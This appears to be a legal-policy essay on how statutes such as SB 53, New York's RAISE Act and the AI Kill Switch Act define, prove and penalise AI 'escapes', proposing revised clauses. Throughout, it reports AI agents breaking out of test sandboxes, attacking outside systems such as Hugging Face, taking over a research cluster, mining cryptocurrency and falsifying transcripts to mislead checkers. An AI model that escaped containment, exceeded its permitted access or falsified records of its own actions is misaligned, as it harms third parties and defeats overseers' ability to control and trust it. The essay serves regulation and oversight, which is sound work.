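Developers of open-weight models have the strongest objection to strict liability because they can't monitor or switch off a copy that a stranger has downloaded. This argument came up in the debate over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reports that open-source developers often don't know what others will do with their products. Mozilla feared that the bill would harm the open-source community and make AI "less safe — not more".

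One reply is that the developer knows more about the model's risks than the victims do. In a commentary on SB 1047, the Institute for Law & AI favoured holding developers liable even when nobody could prove that a specific dangerous capability was foreseeable. Such liability would encourage developers to look for dangerous capabilities. This incentive is especially important for published weights, because the decision to publish is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse.

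The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill offers a compromise in which a developer that releases weights would be responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model and its derivatives, but only for five years. The institute's product liability bill (2026) would not treat the developer as the manufacturer if a third party had "substantially altered" the model. That exception needs a definition of "substantially altered", because a user might remove a model's safety training with a small change to its weights, and the parties would disagree about whether that change was substantial.

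For escape in particular, the open-weight developers have the better argument. A developer that has published a model no longer controls where it runs. The operator of an agent built on that model chooses its tools, credentials and network, so strict liability for an escape should fall on the operator. The original developer could still be liable for negligence if it published a model that it knew, or should have known, was unreasonably dangerous.

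### Words that bring intent back

A legislature can drop intent from a liability clause and then accidentally restore it by using a word like "deceptive" in the definition. If a model loses track of its work and reports a test it never ran, the report is false, but most people would call it a mistake rather than deception unless the model aimed to mislead someone.

The word "attempts" causes the same problem. A regulator can identify a completed copy by where the file is. But if a firewall stopped the transfer, the regulator may need to know the transfer's purpose to tell attempted self-exfiltration from a backup sent to the wrong address. Criminal law generally requires purpose for an attempt, even when the completed offence requires less. "Evade", "conceal" and "subvert" can also imply a purpose.

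Several kinds of evidence could help prove an agent's intent. The agent's written reasoning is the most direct, but case B shows how misleading it can be. Contradictions between records are more persuasive. If an agent tells other agents that it ran a forbidden command, but its transcript shows a harmless one, a court can compare the two records without a theory of machine consciousness. A pattern also helps, because an agent that falsifies only the records of forbidden acts is probably not just confused.

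The best evidence may come from an experiment like Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident. Investigators could restart the agent from a point before the false entry and change one fact, such as whether anyone will check the transcript. If the agent falsifies the record much less often when it expects no check, the false entries are probably meant to mislead the checker. The result would be a difference in rates across many runs, so a court would have to accept statistical evidence.

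Drafters can often avoid words like "deceptive" and "attempts". "Deceptive techniques" could become "a false record of the system's own actions, in a place where the developer's staff or software would rely on it". "Attempts to copy the weights" could become "starts a transfer of the weights that a control interrupts". Both versions would cover some innocent errors, which is acceptable when the consequence is having to file a short report. A criminal penalty should depend on a human's mental state, such as that of a manager who received an alarm, understood it and let the agents keep running.

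## Exceptions for testing

Developers routinely tell AI models to attack mock networks and break out of sandboxes, because they need to know what a model can do before they release it. Most drafts exclude such tests in some form. The exclusion is hard to word because three of the four real cases happened during tests.

### Why drafts exclude tests

Without an exclusion for tests, an agency would receive many reports about attacks on fictional companies. After the incidents in case B, Anthropic built new tests, including tasks that a model can't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 80% of runs in Anthropic's simulation. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 800 reports, and the agency would learn almost nothing from any report after the first.

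A law with no exclusion for testing would also penalise careful developers, because a developer that never tests has nothing to report. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents in case B by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. The two affected organisations it initially reached had not noticed the intrusions. If each discovery had carried a fine, Anthropic would have had a good reason not to search its test runs.

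But tests are also when an agent is especially likely to hurt an outsider. Testers switch off safety filters, give the agent a hacking goal and often use an unreleased model. This set of cases does not include every such incident. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had attacked a real website during exercises run by Irregular, the outside testing company. The circumstances were nearly the same as in case B, including a fictional target that shared its name with a real site. A definition that excluded everything that happens during a test would cover none of these events.

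### Two wordings compared

The narrower exclusion, in California's SB 53, applies only to the clause on deception, and only if the deception happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The other three clauses have no exclusion, so a developer would have to report the injuries they describe even if a test caused them. METR reads the law the same way in its summary of frontier AI regulations.

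The scope of "this behavior" is unclear. The most sensible reading is that the test must have been meant to find out whether a model would deceive its developer to get around controls. Arnold and Llerena ask whether OpenAI designed its test to elicit the specific deceptive technique that the agents used. Requiring that would give little protection to research, since testers who are looking for new kinds of deception can't design a test around a technique they have never seen. At the other extreme, a developer could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit misbehaviour in general.

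On that reading, SB 53's exclusion does not cover the false records in case A, because OpenAI was measuring the agents' ability to hack. The exclusion makes no difference in cases B and C, where Anthropic reported no deception. In all three cases, whether a report is due therefore depends on the rest of the definition.

A drawback of the exclusion is that even alarming deception by a model in a test of deception would not count as a critical safety incident. The state might still learn of it another way. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

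The July FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, copies this exclusion but removes the injury condition from the clause on loss of control. In California's law, that condition also keeps harmless tests out of the clause. Without it, a developer that ordered a model to break out of a sandbox might have to report a successful breakout as a loss of control. The developer could argue that a model following orders is under control, but the bill should specify whether such a test counts.

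The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a much broader exclusion. An event counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions, and uses an adversarial method to find an AI system's flaws. It doesn't define "other structured testing".

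On a natural reading, this excludes the Hugging Face breach in case A, the intrusions in case B, and the exit and posts in case C, since all of them happened during tests. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the sponsors had cited the Hugging Face breach. Yet an identical event would apparently not trigger the bill's emergency power. This may be because the bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

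The exclusion also affects emergency orders, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. If the secretary had learned about the Hugging Face attack while it was under way, OpenAI could have argued that the bill gave the government no power to order a shutdown, because the agents were still taking a test.

OpenAI would have more trouble excluding the agents' first unapproved internet access, because it happened during training, which isn't testing in the ordinary sense. However, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which gives a model tasks and rewards it according to the results. A company could argue that every training task is therefore a structured test. That argument would also exclude the cryptocurrency mining in case D.

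### Whether a test stays controlled

A regulator's best answer is that red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and nobody controlled Hugging Face's servers on OpenAI's behalf. But "controlled" can mean several things. AISI, the British government's testing body, called its July exercise a "controlled evaluation", although it had deliberately opened the internet connection and agents had targeted real people. It presumably meant its staff had chosen the conditions. Control can also mean giving instructions. OpenAI says the prompt in that exercise listed the networks agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

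In an exclusion, "controlled" should mean that the environment actually contains the agent's effects. The other two meanings would let a developer claim the exclusion for nearly any test, including one with an open connection to the internet.

Under this meaning, case A stopped being red-teaming when the agents got out. The bill's second requirement supports the same conclusion, because a red-teaming exercise must simulate real-world conditions and Hugging Face's production systems were not a simulation. The environment in case B was never controlled. Anthropic could say that it had intended to isolate its models, but a developer shouldn't get an exclusion for isolation that it intended and failed to achieve.

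The phrase "other structured testing" undermines this argument. Since the bill treats red-teaming as one kind of structured testing, the "other" kinds are presumably tests that lack at least one of red-teaming's three defining features. A test in an uncontrolled environment would then qualify for the exclusion even though it isn't red-teaming. A court might avoid this result by reading "other structured testing" in light of "red-teaming" and requiring a controlled environment for both. The drafters should delete the phrase from both places where the exclusion appears, the definition of a covered incident and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario.

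### When a model does more than it was asked

The AI Incident Database's entry for case C covers only the model's posts about its exploit and expressly excludes the instructed exit and the requested email. A statute should make the same distinction and treat only the posts as an escape, because nobody asked for them and the model didn't need them to reach the researcher.

This works when the instruction is specific, but less well in the exercises in case B, where Anthropic told the models to find a hidden piece of information without specifying how. Almost any intrusion could be part of carrying out that instruction.

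Testers also can't instruct a model to attack an off-limits system if they want to know whether it will do so on its own initiative. Anthropic's new tests include an exercise that can be solved only by going outside the stated scope. A model that does this exceeds its instructions, but it attacks only a simulation and shows the testers what they wanted to learn. An exclusion that covered only instructed actions would leave this reportable, so the exclusion should also depend on where the effects occur.

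### Three repairs

#### Limit the exclusion to effects inside the test

The first repair would exempt an event only if its effects stayed inside the test environment. It would still exempt attacks on simulated companies, but not the breaches in cases A and B or the agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster, which was outside the test but inside the company. Case C needs an extra rule for outside effects that a tester ordered, since the email had to leave the sandbox to reach the researcher.

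The main problem with a testing exception is that the test environment may include the internet. AISI said that its July incident was not a sandbox escape because it had permitted internet access. A developer could similarly argue that an attack on a stranger's computer stayed within the test environment. The law can prevent this by limiting the environment to systems that the testers listed in advance. Permission to download tools from a site would then not cover attacks on the site's users.

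#### End the exclusion at an outsider's system

A simpler fix would end the exclusion as soon as the agent interacted with any outside party's system. This rule would protect people who never agreed to take part in the test, and a regulator could apply it without deciding what "controlled" means.

The word "touched" is a problem because software constantly contacts other people's computers. The first stage of Anthropic's large transcript search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, though the second stage found nothing as serious apart from case B. Many of the flagged transcripts may not have involved contact with an outside system, but the search is still some evidence that a broad trigger could catch a lot of harmless activity.

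A better trigger would be entering, changing or attacking an outsider's system without permission. But this would miss damage to the developer itself. If the agents in case A had taken over OpenAI's research cluster and left Hugging Face alone, the testing exception would still have excluded the whole episode, despite its importance as a warning.

#### Exclude tests from penalties but not from reports

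The third repair would require developers to report what happened in a test but protect them from punishment for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats the type of incident, the enforcement of reporting and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices. A legislature can therefore ask for information about an event without fining anyone for it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports, so that the government learns about problems without punishing anyone for finding them.

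This repair could bring back the flood of reports, but a legislature could prevent that by accepting periodic totals for routine breakouts or by requiring reports only for near misses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, would cover some serious events that were likely to happen but didn't, for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. One of its examples is harm prevented by a third party's conduct. This happened in AISI's July tests, when a volunteer on a software project refused to accept an agent's malicious code. A report is less urgent if an agent gets through one barrier and the developer's second barrier stops it, because the safeguards have worked.

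A more serious objection is that the repair would protect careless developers along with careful ones. In case A, OpenAI would have had to file a report but faced no penalty, even though it had opened a security incident over its agents' activity less than a week before the breach began. Companies could also reduce their legal risk by labeling their most dangerous work as testing. The protection should therefore depend on how the developer ran the test.

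### A repaired clause

The three repairs work better together. A clause that combines them might read:

> (1) An event during a test is exempt from this law if each of its effects stayed inside the test environment or was one that the tester specifically ordered and was entitled to order. (2) The test environment consists of the systems that the tester listed before the test began. Other systems do not become part of it merely because the AI system can reach or download from them. (3) Whoever runs the test must report any other event to the agency and to the model's developer. No penalty applies to the event if those responsible for the test had checked that its barriers worked, acted promptly on any warning, and reported on time. (4) If the AI system entered, changed or attacked an outside party's system without permission, the report must cover the whole test, including events that clause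 1 would otherwise exempt. (5) This section does not limit anyone's claim for damages. Training an AI system is not a test.

Paragraph 3 names whoever runs the test because the developer may find out later than the tester. AISI discovered the July activity on 28 July, but OpenAI did not learn of its model's part in it until 3 August. Paragraph 4 matters because the earlier events may explain how the agent got out. In case A, a report that began with the first command on Hugging Face's servers would leave out the message board.

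The table shows whether each exclusion would apply. The last column assumes that the event otherwise meets the law's definition of an escape.

| Event | SB 53 exclusion | Kill Switch Act exclusion | Repaired clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: breach of Hugging Face | Does not apply; the test was of hacking | Probably applies | Report; penalty possible, because OpenAI restarted the tests after a security incident without yet understanding how containment had failed |
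| Case B: Anthropic's four incidents | Makes no difference; no deception found | Probably applies, as "other structured testing" | Report; penalty possible, because nobody had made sure that the connection was closed |
| Case C: the exit and email | Makes no difference; no deception reported | Applies | Exempt, because Anthropic ordered them |
| Case C: the posts | Makes no difference; no deception reported | Probably applies | Report; no penalty if Anthropic had checked the barriers and reported on time |

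A developer might respond to paragraph 2 by listing far more systems than a test needs. The clause should therefore bar testers from listing anyone else's system without the owner's permission, except for ordinary use of a public service. That would make some realistic tests harder to run, since a real attacker can use the whole internet. Testers who need that realism could build a copy of the outside service, or ask its owner to take part.

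## Proving an escape and enforcing the rule

To prove an escape, a regulator has to rely largely on the developer's own records of the AI system. The developer makes those records on machines it runs, and the system may have altered them. Legislators can do little about that, but they can decide which records a developer must keep and which side loses a disputed point when records are missing.

### What the records show

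Network and access logs record which machine contacted which address, how much data moved and which credential opened the connection. They are usually the best evidence that an agent escaped, because a firewall or server writes them rather than the agent. But a login identifies an account, not its user, as *Brekka* showed, and encryption hides what a file contained. An agent with administrator control of the machine that stores a log may also be able to delete it.

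A transcript records what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and the results it received. Unlike a firewall log, it can show that the agent knew a transfer was forbidden. However, the agent writes much of the transcript, and in case A some agents falsified theirs.

The software that assigns jobs to chips keeps records of running copies. These records are the main evidence in case G, where an agent started an unapproved copy. A rogue copy might hide inside an approved job, so an investigator should also check whether the chips were busier than the listed jobs can explain.

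The developer rarely holds all the evidence. In case A, Hugging Face had the signs of the attack and OpenAI had the transcripts, and days passed before anyone connected them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of escalation criteria on ten AI incidents and concluded that a trigger can't work if it needs data that nobody holds. The injury condition in the state laws has this flaw in case E, because only a victim could see the harm, and the victim probably wouldn't know which model caused it.

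### The developer decides first

The developer usually learns of an escape before any official does, and also decides whether the legal definition applies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report to give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and "the reasons the incident qualifies". A developer that finds no such reasons files nothing, and no official reviews that decision. Members of the public can also file reports, but the state's Office of Emergency Services only has to review developers' reports.

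Arnold and Llerena object to laws that demand an investigation's findings before the investigation starts, and their objection applies to this form as well as to the definition. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) handles the problem better because it lets a company record what it doesn't yet know, even though it calls for much more information, including the chain of events and any failures of safeguards. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the principle as a duty "to report what is known".

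A legislature could also require developers to write a short explanation whenever they investigate a possible escape and decide not to report it. An auditor could check those decisions later, when more facts are available.

### When the clock starts

The table compares the deadlines. The last column assumes that each text applied to case A and that OpenAI first had the necessary knowledge on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the attack.

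| Text | Deadline | Starting point | Date in case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 4 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 23 July |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 23 July |
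| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including copied weights | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 25 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | The company becomes aware of the incident | 4 August |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Only California's law was in force in July. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Most of the Illinois provisions take effect the same day, according to Wilson Sonsini.

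When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a report due only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders won the shorter period and the words "reasonable belief". Under that wording, a company can't delay the start of the period by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion.

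They achieve little, though, when the definition is as narrow as the one the three states share. If the definition instead covered any agent that had left its recorded environment, what OpenAI staff saw in late May would have met it. A 72-hour deadline would have passed around the beginning of June, more than five weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Under the EU Code, suspicion is enough to create the duty to report, but the five-day deadline runs from when the company becomes "aware of the involvement of their model". A company could argue that suspicion isn't awareness, so the five days haven't started. The Code should use the same word for both the duty and the deadline.

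Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could be reported on a more relaxed timetable so that staff can concentrate on containing the problem. Where a quick report would interfere with containment, they suggest a simple notice first and a full account later. The EU Code already has reporting in stages, with an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Two stages suit an escape well because a two-sentence notice takes minutes to write and may help another company recognise an attack on its own systems.

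### Keeping and obtaining the evidence

The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Investigators need the weights too because they may want to rerun the model from a point within the incident, as Anthropic did in case B.

In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the duty to preserve logs and weights begins only after the Secretary of Homeland Security issues an emergency order. The company has 15 days to report and the Secretary then needs time to decide, so routine deletion could destroy the logs before the duty begins. A better clause would require preservation from the moment anyone responsible for security suspects an escape. Preserved weights can still be stolen, so the developer should keep them encrypted and offline.

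Retention periods elsewhere are longer but cover less. Signatories of the EU Code keep incident documentation for at least five years. Illinois requires large developers to keep audit reports for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither rule helps if the company never collected the relevant log.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But an independent auditor may still examine too little. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, objects that the proposed audit would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether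 its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. For escapes, the auditor should also check how the company responded to each alarm in a sample.

An audit under the Kill Switch Act would come later and would only verify that a company obeyed an emergency order. The bill's subpoena power is more useful because the Secretary could require testimony and documents without first issuing an order, and the bill doesn't limit subpoenas to the developer. An investigator could therefore compare OpenAI's logs with Hugging Face's, or ask a cloud company who rented a server. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. In Europe, the Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

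Employees can reveal an escape that a company has decided not to report. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

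SB 53's whistleblower protection has two gaps for escapes. First, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who notices strange traffic. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer, but without SB 53's special rules. Second, because of the definition, an employee who reveals the copying in case E can't cite a broken reporting duty and has to rely on the danger the copying poses. A whistleblower clause should cover any escape that the employee reasonably believes happened, whether or not the company had to report it.

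### Penalties

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' penalties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but neither law sets a fine for those that don't.

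The Kill Switch Act caps penalties at $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of its emergency provisions. A company that reported 30 days late could owe up to $60 million, and one that ignored a shutdown order for 30 days could owe up to $600 million. A daily penalty is right for both because the company can stop it from growing by complying.

Whether these amounts deter a developer depends on its size. A developer that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is less than the bill's lower ceiling. A developer that earns $20 billion a year takes in $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, in about 26 minutes.

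The bill also excuses a "de minimis violation" or a "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company might call a missed 15-day reporting deadline a technical defect, which would in effect give it 45 days to report. A court should reject that argument, but the drafters could prevent it by excluding late reports from the clause.

High penalties for not reporting can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, particularly if the reporting deadline runs only from when the company becomes aware of one. The Kill Switch Act helps by directing the Secretary to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting a penalty. A separate duty to monitor agents and investigate alarms would help more, because choosing not to look would itself be a breach.

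### Making the developer disprove an escape

American health-privacy law has a way to deal with missing evidence. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Breach Notification Rule* presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure of health information is a breach, and requires the organisation to notify people unless it demonstrates a low probability that the information was compromised. Its assessment must cover at least what the information was, who obtained it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

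Under an interim rule from 2009, the test had been whether the incident posed a significant risk of harm. The department changed it because some organisations may have read that test as "a much higher threshold for breach notification than we intended", according to HealthBlawg's *Final HIPAA Breach Notification Rule* (2013). AI developers would have the same incentive to interpret a harm test in their own favour.

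The presumption matters most when the records don't show what happened. *When do covered entities need to report ransomware incidents to HHS* (2016) describes a question to the department about attacks that locked up patient data with no evidence that anyone had taken it. A spokesperson restated the presumption in reply. Even without evidence that data was taken, the organisation still has to show that a compromise was unlikely.

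An AI law could adapt the rule like this:

> If an AI system or an outsider gained unauthorized access to a place where model weights were stored, the developer must report a suspected escape unless it shows a low probability that the weights were copied. To show this, the developer may not rely on the absence of a log entry if it failed to keep the log or the AI system could have altered it.

In case A, this would have applied to the OpenAI research cluster that agents took over on 19 July, if the cluster held weights. OpenAI might have met the burden easily with a reliable traffic log showing that too little data had left to contain a usable copy. In case D, the developers would have had to check whether any weights had left through the agent's outside connection, and record what they found.

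The developer would still make the first assessment, so the law should require it to keep that assessment and produce it on request. Some reports would also be unnecessary. That is acceptable when a mistake leads only to a short notice, but not when it leads to a conviction. Under *In re Winship* (1970), prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, so a criminal clause can't make the defendant disprove an escape.

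### Statute or regulation

Khan thinks a federal AI law will be unenforceable unless someone precisely defines terms such as "loss of control" and "critical safety incident". She warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from the most technically capable companies it regulates. Precise statutory text also gives developers fair notice, and companies can't remove it by lobbying in a technical consultation.

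Arnold and Llerena argue for narrow rulemaking power because reporting is meant to reveal surprises, and what surprises officials changes over time. Once officials understand a certain kind of incident well, further reports of it may be worth little.

Both sides can find support in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Congress required companies to report "substantial" cyber incidents but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to settle the details. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and, as of August 2025, planned to finalize it by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). Instead, it held more public meetings in June 2026. It had still not issued a final rule when *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reviewed the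 proposal on 4 September, so the reporting duty had not begun more than four years after Congress passed the Act.

The delay shows the danger of a law that does nothing until an agency defines its main term, but the reason for the delay supports leaving the definition to an agency. Commenters feared that CISA's definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). If Congress had put the same broad definition in the statute, it would have had to pass another statute to correct the problem.

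The Kill Switch Act would repeat part of this experiment. The bill itself defines a covered incident, but the duty to report one would begin only when the Secretary, acting through CISA's director, issued a rule. The bill allows 90 days to issue it.

The bill would also let the Secretary update the definitions of which companies and which technology it covers, but not the definition of a covered incident. Similarly, California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" each year, but is not tasked with doing so for "critical safety incident". Yet the incidents of 2026 exposed more problems with the definitions of what must be reported than with the definitions of who must report.

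New York gives its regulator broad rulemaking power, which California does not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York office can consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. It could probably ask for the logs and timelines that the short statutory form omits, though a company might challenge a rule that greatly widened the definition itself.

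The best compromise is for the statute to contain a complete definition that applies from the first day, and to let the agency add or remove reportable events after public consultation. The statute should list a few events that the agency can't remove, such as the copying of unpublished weights to a place the developer doesn't control. The agency should also have no power to widen the definition of a crime.

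### A different bar for each consequence

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that reporting systems in other industries rarely pursue both learning and punishment, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People report less when a report may lead to a fine. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mix the two goals by letting the agency that receives a report share it with other officials, including New York's attorney general, who can sue. A legislature could reduce this problem by barring courts from treating a promptly filed report as an admission, while still allowing the underlying logs as evidence.

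It should also require more proof as the consequences become more serious:

| Consequence | What must have happened | Level of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A suspected escape; no harm or intent needed | Reasonable suspicion; for weights, the developer must show that copying was unlikely |
| Short emergency order | An apparent escape and a continuing danger | The regulator has reasonable grounds |
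| Fine or lasting order | An escape or failure to report, and a breach of a specific duty | The regulator shows that both are more likely than not |
| Criminal penalty | An escape, and a person who was culpable in causing it or letting it continue | The prosecutor proves both beyond a reasonable doubt |

The Kill Switch Act does not fit this scheme well, because it allows an emergency order only once a covered incident "has occurred" and doesn't specify how certain the Secretary must be. A standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" would let the government act on incomplete evidence. The company would need a quick way to challenge a mistake, and the bill already provides part of one. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, during which the order stays in force, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order should also expire after a short period unless the regulator can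 meet the higher standard for a lasting order.

Case A would have passed through these levels over about seven weeks. The internet access in late May would have required a report. The security alert on 27 June could have justified an order to stop the tests for a short time. OpenAI's decision to resume testing after the outage in early July could have supported a fine, if the law had required the company to find out how its containment had failed before resuming. A criminal charge would have needed evidence that a particular person understood what the agents were doing and let them continue, and nobody has published such evidence.
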